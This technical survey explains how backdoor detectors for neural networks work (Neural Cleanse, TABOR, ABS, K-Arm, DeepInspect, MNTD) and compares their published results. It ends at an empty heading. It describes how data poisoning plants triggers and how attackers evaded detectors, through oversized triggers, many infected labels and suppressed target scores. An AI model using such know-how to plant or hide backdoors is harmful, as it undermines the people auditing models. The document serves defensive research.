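# Backdoor detectors that followed Neural Cleanse

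## How Neural Cleanse finds a hidden trigger

A backdoor (also called a trojan) is a behaviour hidden in a neural network that appears only when the input contains a trigger, a pattern that an attacker has chosen. For example, suppose a classifier, a network that gives each image one label from a fixed list, has a backdoor and is used to recognise road signs. It labels ordinary photographs correctly, but labels a stop sign "speed limit" when the sign has a yellow sticker on it. A self-driving car might then drive through the junction without stopping. The sticker is the trigger, and "speed limit" is the target label, the label that the backdoored classifier gives to inputs containing the trigger.

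Neural Cleanse is a method for finding backdoors in a network that somebody else has trained. Wang, Yao and colleagues presented it at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy in May 2019. In *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences*, Guo, Tondi and Barni (2021) call it the first method to reconstruct the trigger from the network itself, an approach now known as trigger inversion.

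### How an attacker plants a backdoor

The road sign example comes from *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017). Training a large network can take weeks on many processors, so users often pay a cloud service to do it, or download a trained network and adapt it. Whoever does the training can poison the data. The attacker copies some training images, pastes the trigger onto each copy, changes the copy's label to the target label, and trains the network on the originals and copies together. The attacker doesn't change the architecture the customer specified. The network still learns its ordinary task from the clean images, but it also learns from the poisoned copies to connect the trigger with the target label.

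A single bright pixel in the corner of an image was enough to trigger a backdoor in a network that read handwritten digits. For US traffic signs, Gu and colleagues tried a yellow square, a picture of a bomb and a picture of a flower, each about the size of a Post-it note. All three backdoored networks labelled more than 90% of the marked stop signs as speed limit signs. Their average accuracy on clean images was between 87.1% and 90.2%, compared with 90.0% for a network without a backdoor. The researchers then photographed a stop sign near their office with a real Post-it note on it, and a backdoored network labelled it a speed limit sign with 95% confidence. The backdoor remained after a user partially retrained the network for Swedish signs, and the trigger cut the retrained network's accuracy from 74.9% to 61.6%.

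A customer who tests the network on held-out images will see none of this, because none of those images contains the trigger.

### What the defender has to work with

Some defences inspect the training data, and others check each input as it arrives. *Detection of Backdoors in Trained Classifiers Without Access to the Training Set* (Xiang, Miller and Kesidis, 2019) describes a defender who has only the trained network and some clean examples. Users of a phone app are in this position, as are owners of an old system whose training data has been lost.

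Wang and colleagues also assume that the defender can read the network's weights, has a set of correctly labelled clean images and can use a GPU. The defender has no poisoned images and does not know whether a trigger exists, what it looks like or which label it targets. As a shortcut, they tried checking whether the network's ordinary mistakes lean towards one label, but this consistently failed on their backdoored traffic sign model.

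Neural Cleanse concentrates on backdoors that work on inputs from every class, which this report calls universal backdoors. A label-specific backdoor works only on inputs from one chosen class, the victim class. For example, a sticker might make the model classify stop signs as speed limit signs without changing how it classifies other signs.

### The search for a trigger

Making a clean network label every sign "speed limit" would normally require changing a large part of each picture, but in a network with a universal backdoor, adding a small trigger such as a sticker is enough. The smallest change that moves all images into the target label can therefore be no bigger than the trigger, and it should be much smaller than the change needed for any other label. Neural Cleanse measures the smallest change for each label and compares the results.

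To do so it needs a general description of "putting a trigger on an image":

x' = (1 − m)·x + m·Δ

Here x is the clean image and x' is the stamped one. Δ is the pattern, an image of the same size that holds the trigger's colours. The mask m holds one number between 0 and 1 for each pixel. The original pixel stays where m is 0, the pattern replaces it where m is 1, and the two blend for values in between. Real BadNets-style triggers need only zeros and ones, but the in-between values let an optimizer adjust the mask gradually.

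For a candidate label y, the method then looks for the mask and pattern that minimize

ℓ(y, f(x')) + λ·|m|

over the defender's clean images. The network's output for the stamped image is f(x'), and ℓ is the classification loss (cross-entropy), which is low when the network assigns the image to y. The term |m| is the L1 norm of the mask, the sum of its entries. For a mask of zeros and ones this is simply the number of pixels covered, so an opaque 4×4 square has a norm of 16. The weight λ sets the price of a larger mask. If it is too low the pattern spreads over the picture, and if it is too high the pattern shrinks until it no longer works. Wang and colleagues adjust λ during the search so that the pattern sends more than 99% of the clean images to y.

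The search runs once for every label, as if each were the target. It always returns a pattern, even in a clean network. For example, pasting a whole speed limit sign over every image would make a clean network output "speed limit" every time. A recovered pattern is therefore not evidence of a backdoor until its size is compared with the sizes of the patterns for the other labels.

### The outlier test

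Neural Cleanse uses the median absolute deviation to decide whether a mask is suspiciously small. It takes the median of all the mask sizes, measures each size's distance from it, and takes the median of those distances. It then multiplies this median distance by 1.4826, which makes it comparable to a standard deviation if the sizes follow a normal distribution. A label's anomaly index is its own distance divided by this scaled value, and an index above 2 marks an outlier. Only small outliers count as suspicious, since an unusually large mask doesn't suggest a shortcut.

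Suppose a network has ten labels and the search returns masks of these (invented) sizes:

15, 52, 55, 58, 60, 61, 63, 65, 68, 70

The median is 60.5. The distances from it range from 0.5 to 45.5, with a median of 5. The smallest mask therefore scores 45.5 / (1.4826 × 5), or about 6.1, far above the threshold. The next smallest, 52, scores about 1.1. The test flags the first label as the target of a backdoor.

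The same mask would score only about 2.8 with an ordinary mean and standard deviation, because the outlier lowers the mean and increases the spread. Medians resist this as long as outliers are few. If the five smallest masks in the list all measured 15, the median would fall to 38, the median distance would rise to 23, and each of the five would score 0.67. The test would then pass a network with backdoors in half its labels.

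### The 2019 experiments

Wang and colleagues tested six backdoored networks. They made four themselves with the BadNets method, using a white square covering about 1% of the image as the trigger: a digit classifier (MNIST, 10 labels), a traffic sign classifier (GTSRB, 43 labels) and two face recognition models (PubFig, 65 labels, and YouTube Face, 1,283 labels). The other two, Trojan Square and Trojan Watermark, were face recognition models with 2,622 labels from the earlier Trojan Attack work, which used triggers designed to excite particular neurons.

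All six backdoored models scored above 3 on the anomaly index, and their clean counterparts scored below 2. The scores still separated the two groups when the defender had only half of the test images to search with.

Neural Cleanse was less reliable at identifying the target label. In the YouTube Face model it flagged the true target and 23 clean labels, and in Trojan Square it flagged one clean label. Neural Cleanse argues that these warnings are useful because the flagged labels are easier to reach than the rest. A threshold of 2 is also loose for a model with so many labels. Under a normal distribution, about 29 of 1,282 clean labels would cross it by chance. But the clean version of the YouTube Face model produced no flags, so chance alone cannot explain the extra ones.

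The search was also slow. On the YouTube Face model, it took an average of 14.6 seconds per label and 5.2 hours for all 1,283 labels on a single GPU. For the larger Trojan models, a full scan could take up to 17 days. Because the ranking of labels by mask size settles after about ten rounds of optimization, Neural Cleanse stopped early and ran the full search only on the 100 most suspicious labels and on 100 random ones for comparison. This cut the YouTube Face scan to 1.3 hours. It still caught the target label but wrongly flagged nine others.

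### Retraining on the recovered trigger

A recovered trigger can also be used to repair the network. Wang and colleagues took a tenth of the original training data (all of it for PubFig, which has few images), stamped the recovered trigger on a fifth of those images, kept the correct labels and trained the network for one more pass. This teaches the network to ignore the pattern. They then measured the attack success rate, the share of inputs carrying the attacker's original trigger that the network assigns to the target label. For comparison, they also retrained the network on clean images alone.

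| Model | Attack success before | After retraining on the recovered trigger | After retraining on clean images only |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.90% | 0.57% | 93.37% |
| GTSRB | 97.40% | 0.14% | 95.69% |
| YouTube Face | 97.20% | 6.70% | 95.10% |
| PubFig | 97.03% | 6.09% | 93.30% |
| Trojan Square | 99.90% | 3.70% | 10.91% |
| Trojan Watermark | 97.60% | 0.00% | 0.00% |

In the four BadNets models, retraining with the recovered trigger weakened the backdoor, but retraining on clean images alone had little effect. In the two Trojan models, almost any retraining weakened the backdoor. The largest loss of ordinary accuracy was 3.6 percentage points, on traffic signs.

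The repair worked even where the recovered trigger looked nothing like the real one. In the BadNets models, the recovered trigger appeared in the correct corner with roughly the correct shape, although in PubFig its mask had a norm of 171, compared with 576 for the original. In the Trojan models, it appeared elsewhere in the image and was less than a sixth of the original's size. The search looks for the smallest pattern that works, which may be smaller than the one the attacker used. This mismatch matters for other kinds of repair. When Neural Cleanse switched off the neurons that responded most to the recovered trigger in Trojan Square, the attacker's own trigger still succeeded 87.3% of the time.

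### Where the method failed

Neural Cleanse also reports attempts to defeat its own detector, mostly on the traffic sign model. Once the white square was enlarged beyond 14×14 pixels of the 32×32 image, the mask for the target label was as large as those for clean labels, and the outlier test missed it. The limit depends on the task. It was 18% of the image for digits and 39% for YouTube Face, where making the model classify every face as one particular person takes a larger mask even without a backdoor.

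Backdoors in many labels at once also made one another harder to detect. On traffic signs, detection became very difficult once more than 8 of the 43 labels had their own triggers. The comparison between labels failed, but the searches still recovered the correct trigger for each infected label. A cautious defender could therefore retrain the network on the patterns recovered for all labels, without waiting for the detector to flag any. In a test on a network with a backdoor in every label, this retraining reduced average attack success to 2.83%.

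Several triggers for one label pose a different problem, because a single search returns only one pattern. In a test with nine squares in different positions, all leading to the same traffic sign label, one run found and removed only one trigger. It took three rounds of detection and retraining to bring the attack success rate of all nine below 5%. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), on a US government research program in backdoor detection, still lists this case among the weaknesses of trigger inversion.

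The basic method misses label-specific backdoors because no small pattern moves every class into the target. To find them, Wang and colleagues searched each pair of victim class and target label separately. This worked in the one case they tried, a single pair of digits, but searching every pair can be slow. At 14.6 seconds a search, the 1.6 million pairs of the YouTube Face model would take about nine months on one GPU. They suggested a divide-and-conquer scheme to reduce this time but left its evaluation to future work. Xiang and colleagues built their own detector around such pairs from the start.

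### The assumptions that later detectors attacked

Neural Cleanse depends most heavily on the trigger being a small, fixed patch. If an attacker instead alters every pixel slightly, the penalty on the mask steers the search towards the wrong kind of pattern. *CLIP-Inspector* (Jindal, Anand and colleagues, 2026) adapted Neural Cleanse to CLIP, a model that matches images with text, and tested it on backdoors that included faint triggers spread over the whole picture. The adapted version's ROC-AUC, the chance that a detector scores a random backdoored model above a random clean one, was 0.495, no better than guessing. *LoRA as Oracle* (Arazzi and Nocera, 2026) still uses the same search objective to recover triggers before removing them, but it takes a large, diffuse mask as a sign that the real trigger covers the whole image and that this search cannot capture it. Even for local patches, the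 recovered pattern can be scattered and too large, which is the fault TABOR was designed to correct.

The outlier test also assumes that few labels are infected. ABS avoids comparing labels by starting from individual neurons. The defender also needs clean images from the right domain, which someone who has only downloaded a network may not have, and enough time to search every label or every pair of labels. K-Arm tried to shorten that search.

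## Improving the search for triggers: TABOR, ABS and K-Arm

Three detectors published between 2019 and 2021 kept the trigger search from Neural Cleanse but tried to improve it. TABOR changes the criteria for a good trigger, ABS uses individual neurons to guide the search, and K-Arm selects which labels get the computing time. *Better Trigger Inversion Optimization in Backdoor Scanning* (2022) describes all three as built on Neural Cleanse.

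### TABOR's four penalties

Guo, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *TABOR*, trained one clean and one backdoored traffic sign classifier and examined the patterns that a trigger search recovered from them. Many were wrong in recognisable ways. Some were far too large, and others were scattered across the picture. Some looked like plausible triggers but lay over the sign itself, and others covered the true trigger along with much of the area around it.

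TABOR adds a penalty for each of these faults. It keeps the mask m, the pattern Δ and the classification loss ℓ from Neural Cleanse, and minimizes

ℓ(y, f(x')) + R₁ + R₂ + R₃ + R₄

R₁ penalises large triggers. Neural Cleanse already does this with the L1 norm of the mask. TABOR uses an elastic net, which adds the L2 norm (the square root of the sum of squares), and applies it to the mask and to any pattern colours outside the mask.

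R₂ penalises scattered triggers by summing the squared differences between each mask value and its neighbours to the right and below. A solid 4×4 block in the middle of an image scores 16, one for each pixel-length of its perimeter. Sixteen isolated pixels cover the same area but score 64.

R₃ penalises triggers that cover the main object. TABOR blanks out the masked area of a clean image and checks whether the network still gives the image its correct label. If the mask covers the object, the network can no longer classify it correctly and the penalty rises.

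R₄ deals with irrelevant pixels. The network receives the trigger alone, with the rest of the image blank, and the penalty is high unless the network still outputs the target label. The trigger therefore has to produce that label by itself, and the size penalty can remove pixels that contribute nothing.

The penalties have six adjustable weights between them. TABOR starts with low weights, raises them while the recovered trigger works often enough, and lowers them when it doesn't.

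TABOR also replaces mask size in the outlier test with a combined quality score:

log(area) + log(scatter) − log(a) − log(b) − log(c)

Area is the share of pixels the trigger covers, and scatter is the measure from R₂, scaled to the image. The other three terms are success rates: how often the trigger produces the target label (a), how often the network recognises the original object once the trigger area is blank (b), and how often the trigger alone produces the target label (c). A low score is suspicious. Because the terms are logarithms, halving the area lowers the score as much as doubling one of the success rates.

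Both R₃ and the rate b rest on the assumption that triggers sit in corners. Guo and colleagues consider only geometric shapes and common symbols in a corner of the image, arguing that a trigger in the middle might hide something a human viewer needs to see. But an attacker can put a trigger elsewhere. The Post-it note in the BadNets experiment, for example, was on the stop sign itself. TABOR could still recover such a trigger if the sign remained readable with that patch blank, but otherwise the penalty would make the trigger harder to find.

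Guo and colleagues used the F1 score to measure how well a recovered trigger matched the real one. It combines the share of the recovered mask that lies inside the true trigger with the share of the true trigger that the mask covers, and equals 1 for a perfect match. For an 8×8 white square at the bottom right of traffic sign images, TABOR scored 0.966 and Neural Cleanse 0.578. Neural Cleanse did better on an 8×8 Firefox logo at the top right, scoring 0.556 to TABOR's 0.443. TABOR also typically flagged some clean labels in backdoored networks, which Guo and colleagues consider harmless because retraining on the extra patterns does not reduce accuracy.

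### Conflicting results for Neural Cleanse

Guo and colleagues also report that Neural Cleanse missed many of their traffic sign backdoors. This is surprising, because Wang and colleagues had detected triggers of the same sizes on the same dataset.

| | Wang and colleagues | Guo and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Network | 6 convolutional and 3 pooling layers | 6 convolutional and 2 pooling layers |
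| Triggers | White squares at the bottom right, 4×4 to 16×16 | White squares at the top left or bottom right, and Firefox logos at the top right or bottom left, 6×6 to 14×14 |
| Target label | Chosen at random | Class 33 |
| Images used in the search | Training images, with a second test on half the test images | Test images |
| Repetition | Anomaly index averaged over 10 rounds | One result listed for each trigger |
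| Result for Neural Cleanse | Detected squares up to 14×14 | Missed many triggers and flagged a clean network |

The logos cannot explain the whole difference, since Neural Cleanse also missed white squares. The choice of images is also an unlikely cause, because Wang and colleagues' detector still worked with test images, at least for small triggers. Guo and colleagues tried four values for the weight on mask size, using the 8×8 square, and found that changing the weight had almost no effect.

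Other settings may matter more. The published code for Neural Cleanse comes with a warning that incorrect configuration has led to poor detection in several cases. Guo and colleagues' results also vary with the network. When they put the 8×8 square into a deeper traffic sign classifier, with ten convolutional layers, Neural Cleanse found it without any false alarms. In another test, they used a traffic sign network with two backdoors. According to the main text, Neural Cleanse failed to find any backdoor, but according to a figure caption, it detected the backdoor with some false positives.

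A third set of results falls between the two. In *ABS*, Liu, Lee and colleagues (2019) tested Neural Cleanse on traffic sign networks with triggers covering about 6% of the image, close to an 8×8 square. With the full training set, Neural Cleanse detected between 60% and 78% of the patch and perturbation backdoors in three network designs. The outcome also depended on the random starting point. In one network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the search for the "airplane" label recovered something close to the real trigger 60% of the time and a shape that resembled a wing the other 40%.

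Random starts could therefore explain some of the misses, but not why one team saw consistent success up to 14×14 and another saw frequent failure. The cause of that conflict remains unknown, because neither paper tests the differences in network, training and configuration one at a time.

### How ABS uses individual neurons

ABS (Artificial Brain Stimulation) is named after the medical practice of applying a current to part of the brain and observing the response. Liu and colleagues reasoned that if a trigger makes a network ignore everything else in an image, at least one neuron inside the network probably responds to that trigger and pushes the output strongly towards the target label. A defender can look for this neuron without knowing the trigger.

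ABS runs a clean image through the network and records each neuron's activation, which is the number the neuron passes to the next layer. It then changes one neuron's activation, keeps the others in that layer fixed, and observes the network's score for each label. In the paper's illustration, a neuron has an activation of 20 on a clean image. Raising it to 70 increases the score for "car" from 0.1 to 1.2, which is enough to change the classification.

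Calculating this response exactly can take time that grows exponentially with the number of layers, so ABS samples a range of activation values and adds more samples where the response bends. It repeats the test on images from different classes. For each label, it keeps the smallest rise across these images, since a trigger should work on all of them. It then ranks neurons by the gap between the label that rises most and the runner-up. This helps exclude neurons that respond to ordinary features. For example, one harmless neuron in the experiments raised two labels by similar amounts, probably because the two classes shared a feature.

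A high rank does not prove that a neuron is part of a backdoor, so ABS tests the top ten. For each one, it searches for a small patch that excites the neuron while changing the rest of its layer as little as possible. An ordinary neuron often cannot be excited this way, because the parts of the image that affect it also affect its neighbours. ABS uses 30% of the available images to build the patch and tests it on the others. If the patch moves nearly all of them to one label, the network is probably backdoored. A variant of the search recovers simple image filters that a patch cannot represent, such as an Instagram filter that turns the picture yellowish.

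ABS needs only one clean image per label. However, it assumes that each target label has a single trigger, that the trigger works on inputs from every class, and that exciting one neuron is enough to reveal it.

Liu and colleagues tested ABS on 177 backdoored and 144 clean models, across seven network designs and six datasets. They made 170 of the backdoored models and took the other seven from earlier work. The recovered triggers succeeded on at least 90% of the held-out images in almost every group of backdoored models. The lowest success rate was 77%, for a bomb-shaped trigger in a system that locates traffic signs. In most groups of clean models, the best recovered pattern did much worse, but it reached 80% in some clean CIFAR-10 models. Two such patterns resembled deer antlers and made the network classify other images as deer.

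The paper compares these results with those of Neural Cleanse, but the two methods' figures measure different things. On CIFAR-10 patches and perturbations, ABS has a "detection rate" of 98% to 100%, against 60% to 73% for Neural Cleanse with the full training set and 7% to 27% with one image per label. The Neural Cleanse figures are the share of backdoored models in which it found the target label. The ABS figures are the average success rate of its recovered triggers, so they don't show how many models ABS would catch at a fixed threshold.

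Running times are easier to compare. On one traffic sign network, ABS took 234 seconds and Neural Cleanse took 15,800. On a face recognition network with 2,622 labels, ABS finished in about five hours, while Neural Cleanse had not finished after 96 hours.

Liu and colleagues also trained backdoored networks to evade ABS, for instance by spreading the trigger's effect over many neurons. ABS still detected them, but only after it tried the top 40 candidates instead of the top ten. The ranking was therefore a possible weak point even in the original tests.

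### How K-Arm divides its effort

Four of the six people who developed ABS also worked on K-Arm. In *Backdoor Scanning for Deep Neural Networks through K-Arm Optimization*, Shen, Liu and colleagues (2021) worked on models from the US government's TrojAI program. These models could contain universal or label-specific backdoors, and in the program's second round a detector had an average of 600 seconds per model.

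An exhaustive search cannot meet that limit. A model with 23 classes has 23 possible targets for a universal backdoor and 23×22 = 506 pairs of victim class and target label, so it needs 529 separate searches. Neural Cleanse could not finish scanning such a model in 15 hours.

Neural Cleanse saves time by dropping unpromising labels after a few optimization steps, but this risks dropping the true target label. In one TrojAI model with 14 classes, the target label's trigger was still larger than most after ten steps, so a detector that kept only the five labels with the smallest triggers would have dropped it.

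K-Arm treats the choice as a multi-armed bandit problem, in which a gambler must decide which of several slot machines to play. Each possible label or pair is an arm, and each pull is one round of optimization. A round ends when the search finds a smaller trigger that still works on more than 99% of the images, or after ten passes over the data.

K-Arm first gives every arm two rounds. It then picks the arm with the highest selection score about 70% of the time and a random arm the other 30%. The random choices give a label that started poorly a chance to improve its score.

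An arm's score depends on how much its trigger has shrunk for the time spent on it and how small the trigger is now. (The printed formula subtracts the sizes in the opposite order, so faster shrinking would lower the score, but the text makes the intended meaning clear.) At first, triggers are large and the rate of shrinking matters most. Later, as shrinking slows, size matters more. K-Arm continues until it finds a small enough trigger or runs out of time. It compares the smallest trigger with a fixed threshold, so unlike Neural Cleanse it does not need most labels to be clean, but someone has to choose a threshold that suits the models.

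After the first two rounds, the true target had the smallest trigger in only 60% to 70% of a sample of backdoored TrojAI models. By the end of the search, this had risen to around 90%. In the rest, the true target never had the smallest trigger.

### Pre-screening and the symmetry check

Two rounds on each of 529 arms would still take a long time, so K-Arm removes most of them before the search. Poisoned training images contain ordinary objects from other classes but have the target label, so the network may learn to score that label slightly higher even when there is no trigger. K-Arm runs the clean images through the network and keeps a label as a possible universal target if it ranks in the top 25% of labels for at least 65% of the images. For a pair, the target must rank that high for at least 90% of images from the victim class. On ImageNet models with 1,000 classes, this left about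 20 candidates for a universal backdoor.

An attacker who knows about pre-screening can train the network to suppress the target label's score on clean images. In a test on ten CIFAR-10 models, this reduced the detection rate from 100% to 40%, but it also cut ordinary accuracy from 80.0% to 65.5%, a drop that a customer would probably notice.

K-Arm's symmetry check is meant to avoid mistaking natural features for triggers. One clean TrojAI model had two classes of sign that looked alike. A small patch resembling the symbol on one sign made the network mistake the other sign for it, and a patch of similar size worked in the opposite direction. A backdoor usually works in only one direction. If an attacker has trained the network to misclassify stop signs as speed limit signs, making it misclassify speed limit signs as stop signs should still require a large change. K-Arm searches in both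 directions and divides one selection score by the other, which favours pairs where the forward direction is much easier. It applies this check only to label-specific backdoors, because such confusion rarely arises with universal ones.

### The comparison on TrojAI models

Shen and colleagues compared the detectors on 3,231 models from the training sets of the first four TrojAI rounds. They left out models with image filters as triggers because some of the older methods could not handle such triggers. Each entry shows the share of models classified correctly, followed by the average time per model.

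| Method | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | 72%, 624 s | over 30,000 s | over 30,000 s | over 30,000 s |
| Neural Cleanse, dropping labels early | 71%, 508 s | 51%, 3,708 s | 58%, 3,483 s | 55%, 3,210 s |
| ABS | 67%, 543 s | 62%, 1,527 s | 71%, 1,435 s | 79%, 525 s |
| TABOR | 80%, 1,142 s | 55%, over 32,000 s | 60%, over 30,000 s | 60%, over 35,000 s |
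| K-Arm, basic | 90%, 276 s | 76%, 1,957 s | 79%, 1,740 s | 82%, 1,624 s |
| K-Arm with pre-screening | not run | 75%, 141 s | 79%, 166 s | 80%, 111 s |
| K-Arm with pre-screening and symmetry check | not run | 89%, 341 s | 91%, 291 s | 89%, 204 s |

Pre-screening made K-Arm more than ten times faster and lowered its accuracy by at most two percentage points. The symmetry check then raised accuracy by between 9 and 14 points, which suggests that natural features caused many of the errors. Shen and colleagues think these features also explain why exhaustive searching did not help Neural Cleanse and TABOR. The longer a search runs on a clean label, the more likely it is to find a small natural feature and raise a false alarm.

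TABOR beat Neural Cleanse by eight points in round 1, a modest gain given that Guo and colleagues described Neural Cleanse as failing almost completely. Some TrojAI triggers also had to be in a particular position relative to the sign, which does not fit TABOR's assumption about corners.

On TrojAI, ABS fell well short of the results in its own paper. In one round 1 model, the neuron that responded to the trigger ranked 134th, and ABS tried only the top ten, so it never attempted to build the right trigger. Many TrojAI backdoors were also label-specific, which the original ABS was not designed to detect. Its 79% score in round 4 is misleading, because the ROC-AUC was 0.55, barely better than guessing. Leaving out the filter backdoors probably made clean models the majority, so a detector could score well by labelling most models clean. ABS did classify all 14 models correctly in a test on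 ImageNet, where the attacker had built the universal triggers to activate chosen neurons.

Shen and colleagues chose K-Arm's settings using 40 of the round 2 models, which could have favoured it in this comparison. But K-Arm also outperformed ABS on hidden models that the program ran on its own server. Its ROC-AUC was 0.90 or 0.91 in all four rounds, with filter triggers included, compared with 0.48 to 0.70 for ABS.

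### Triggers that are not patches

A trigger can also be a change to the whole image, such as a slight warping, that alters different pixels in each picture. *Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers* (Wang, Mei and colleagues, 2022) presented FeatureRE, which searches for an image transformation that produces nearly the same pattern in some of the network's internal features whatever the original picture shows. In tests on digit and traffic sign models with warping triggers, FeatureRE classified 90% of the models correctly, compared with 50% to 75% for TABOR, ABS and K-Arm, but each test used only 20 models.

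## Generated triggers and trained classifiers: DeepInspect and MNTD

TABOR, ABS and K-Arm all need clean images to search for a trigger. DeepInspect instead recovers substitute images from the network itself. MNTD needs a little clean data, but rather than search for a trigger, it trains thousands of networks with and without backdoors and learns to distinguish the two groups by their outputs. Weight analysis learns the same distinction from the networks' parameters.

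### How DeepInspect works without clean images

Training data often contains personal information, so a supplier may share a network without the images used to train it. Chen, Fu and colleagues (2019) designed *DeepInspect*, a three-step detector, for this case.

The first is model inversion, which recovers a substitute dataset. For each label t, DeepInspect adjusts an image x by gradient descent to minimize

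1 − f(x; t) + AuxInfo(x)

Here f(x; t) is the probability that the network gives to label t, and AuxInfo is an optional term for other constraints on the image. The network confidently assigns the resulting image to t, whether or not it resembles a real photograph.

Next, DeepInspect trains a generator, a second network that takes random noise and a label and produces a trigger for that label. Neural Cleanse replaces pixels through a mask, but DeepInspect simply adds the trigger to the image. The generator learns by minimizing

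L_trigger + γ₁·L_GAN + γ₂·L_pert

L_trigger is low when the inspected network assigns the altered image to the chosen label. L_GAN comes from generative adversarial networks, in which a generator learns to make images that another network cannot tell from real ones. DeepInspect uses the inspected network as this other network and keeps its weights fixed. L_pert is zero until the trigger's L1 norm passes a threshold, and then grows with the excess. Chen and colleagues choose the loss weights γ₁ and γ₂ so that the triggers succeed at least 95% of the time.

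Finally, DeepInspect compares the trigger sizes of all labels. It uses Neural Cleanse's outlier test with the same threshold of 2, but estimates the normal spread only from labels whose triggers are smaller than the median.

DeepInspect uses a single generator for all labels, which saves time when there are many of them. For large images, it also trains an autoencoder, a network that compresses images and then reconstructs them, so that the generator can work with the compressed version.

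### DeepInspect against Neural Cleanse

Chen and colleagues tested five backdoored networks, which scored between 3.15 and 6.91, while their clean counterparts scored below 2. On traffic signs, Neural Cleanse missed square triggers of 2×2, 12×12 and 16×16 pixels, and DeepInspect missed none. In another test, a single trigger sent digits to a label chosen at random from a set of three, five or seven. Neural Cleanse missed all three backdoors, and DeepInspect missed only the one with seven targets.

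However, Chen and colleagues ran Neural Cleanse on images recovered by model inversion, which it was not designed for. This probably explains why it missed a 2×2 square trigger, which is normally easy to detect. When they gave both methods clean data, detection performance was "comparable".

According to a 2020 survey of backdoor attacks and defences, DeepInspect is worse at detection than Neural Cleanse because it lacks training data. The original results neither support this nor rule it out. DeepInspect did better when both methods used recovered images and about as well when both used clean ones, but Chen and colleagues do not report the comparison the survey makes, between DeepInspect with recovered images and Neural Cleanse with clean ones. The nearest substitute is Wang and colleagues' own traffic sign test, in which Neural Cleanse had clean images but missed square triggers larger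 than 14×14. DeepInspect detected a 16×16 square without clean images, but in a different network.

The missing data has a clearer effect on repair. After retraining on recovered images and generated triggers, the attacker's trigger still worked 7.4% to 9.7% of the time. With clean data, the rate fell to about 3%.

Neural Cleanse was 1.7 times faster than DeepInspect on digits and 1.2 times faster on traffic signs, both of which have few labels. DeepInspect was 5.3 times faster on a network with 1,000 labels and 9.7 times faster on face recognition networks with 2,622. The same team's follow-up, *An Adaptive Black-box Backdoor Detection Method for Deep Neural Networks* (2022), nevertheless lists running time on large models as DeepInspect's main drawback.

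### Whether DeepInspect is black-box

Chen and colleagues call DeepInspect "black-box" and say it needs only the input size, the number of labels and the network's confidence scores, all of which an online service could provide. But the generator learns by gradient descent, so the defender has to trace the effect of each pixel back through the inspected network, which requires the network's weights. Guo, Li and Liu (2021), in *AEVA*, therefore conclude that DeepInspect is not strictly black-box. Their own detector uses only the final label for each input and estimates gradients from many queries.

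Under the definition in *DeBackdoor* (Popovic, Sadeghi and colleagues, 2025), the defender can run the model on any input but cannot manipulate it or calculate its gradients. DeepInspect as published does not meet this definition because, although it works without clean data, the defender still needs the network file.

### How MNTD learns to recognise backdoors

*Detecting AI Trojans Using Meta Neural Analysis* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2019) presents Meta Neural Trojan Detection (MNTD), which treats detection as an ordinary classification problem where each example is a whole network. The classifier is called a meta-classifier, and the networks it is trained on are called shadow models.

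The defender trains 2,048 clean shadow models and 2,048 backdoored ones for the same task as the suspect model. In most of the experiments, the defender's clean dataset was 2% the size of the full training set, so the shadow models were often inaccurate. On CIFAR-10, clean shadow models were 39% accurate, compared with 61% for the clean models under test.

Because the defender doesn't know what the attacker did, the backdoors need to vary widely. Xu and colleagues call their solution jumbo learning. For every backdoored shadow model, they draw random settings for the formula

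x' = (1 − m)·x + m·((1 − α)·t + α·x)

The mask m sets the trigger's shape and position, t is its pattern, and α is its transparency. The target label and the share of poisoned training data, between 5% and 50%, are also random. On images, most triggers are squares between 2×2 and 5×5 pixels, and about a fifth are faint patterns over the whole picture. The same scheme works for other kinds of data, where a trigger can be a fraction of a second of sound in a voice command or one or two random words in a movie review.

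MNTD then feeds ten inputs, called queries, to each shadow model and joins the outputs into one list. For a model with ten labels, this gives 100 numbers. A small two-layer network, the meta-classifier, uses the list to score how likely the model is to be backdoored.

Clean and backdoored models behave alike on most inputs, so the choice of queries matters. MNTD starts with random noise and tunes the queries and the meta-classifier together by gradient descent to reduce classification errors. Without this tuning, the ROC-AUC fell by as much as 30 percentage points. The gradients pass through the defender's own shadow models, and the suspect model only has to answer ten queries, so MNTD needs only black-box access to it. Text models are an exception because the tuned queries are not real words, so the defender has to insert them after the embedding layer.

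### MNTD's results

Xu and colleagues tested MNTD on five kinds of data, with 256 clean models for each and 256 backdoored models for each type of trigger. Local triggers replace part of the input, and blended triggers mix a faint pattern into all of it. The table gives the ROC-AUC.

| Data | Trigger | MNTD | Neural Cleanse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | Local | 0.998 | 0.924 |
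| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | Blended | 1.000 | 0.899 |
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | Local | 0.920 | 0.537 |
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | Blended | 0.955 | 0.572 |
| Spoken commands | Local | 0.999 | 0.912 |
| Spoken commands | Blended | 0.998 | 0.967 |
| Household and business electricity use | Local | 0.981 | not applicable |
| Household and business electricity use | Blended | 1.000 | not applicable |
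| Movie reviews | Local | 0.892 | not applicable |

Neural Cleanse could not handle the last two tasks because each has only two labels, and its outlier test needs at least three. On the other tasks, the comparison favours MNTD in one respect, because the attacker's triggers came from nearly the same random family as those in the shadow models, although no exact setting appeared in both.

The tests on attacks left out of training are therefore more informative. In an all-to-all attack, the trigger makes the network label each class as the next one, so a 3 is classified as a 4. A parameter attack retrains a finished network on a trigger designed for that network. A latent attack plants a backdoor that does nothing until a user adapts the network to a new task.

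| Attack | MNTD, digits | Neural Cleanse, digits | MNTD, CIFAR-10 | Neural Cleanse, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All-to-all | 1.000 | 0.515 | 0.986 | 0.523 |
| Parameter | 1.000 | 0.5 or less | 0.989 | 0.531 |
| Latent | 0.991 | 0.950 | 0.928 | 0.838 |

MNTD also worked on larger triggers in new shapes, such as a heart or a diagonal line, scoring at least 0.967 on digits and 0.894 on CIFAR-10. New network designs were harder. For classifiers of dogs and cats, Xu and colleagues trained the meta-classifier on five designs and tested it on a sixth. The ROC-AUC was between 0.81 and 0.90, though they used only 64 shadow models of each design.

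The detector needed backdoored examples to work across tasks. A version trained only on clean shadow models did well on electricity data, but did no better than guessing on movie reviews and on digit images with blended triggers.

### The randomised version

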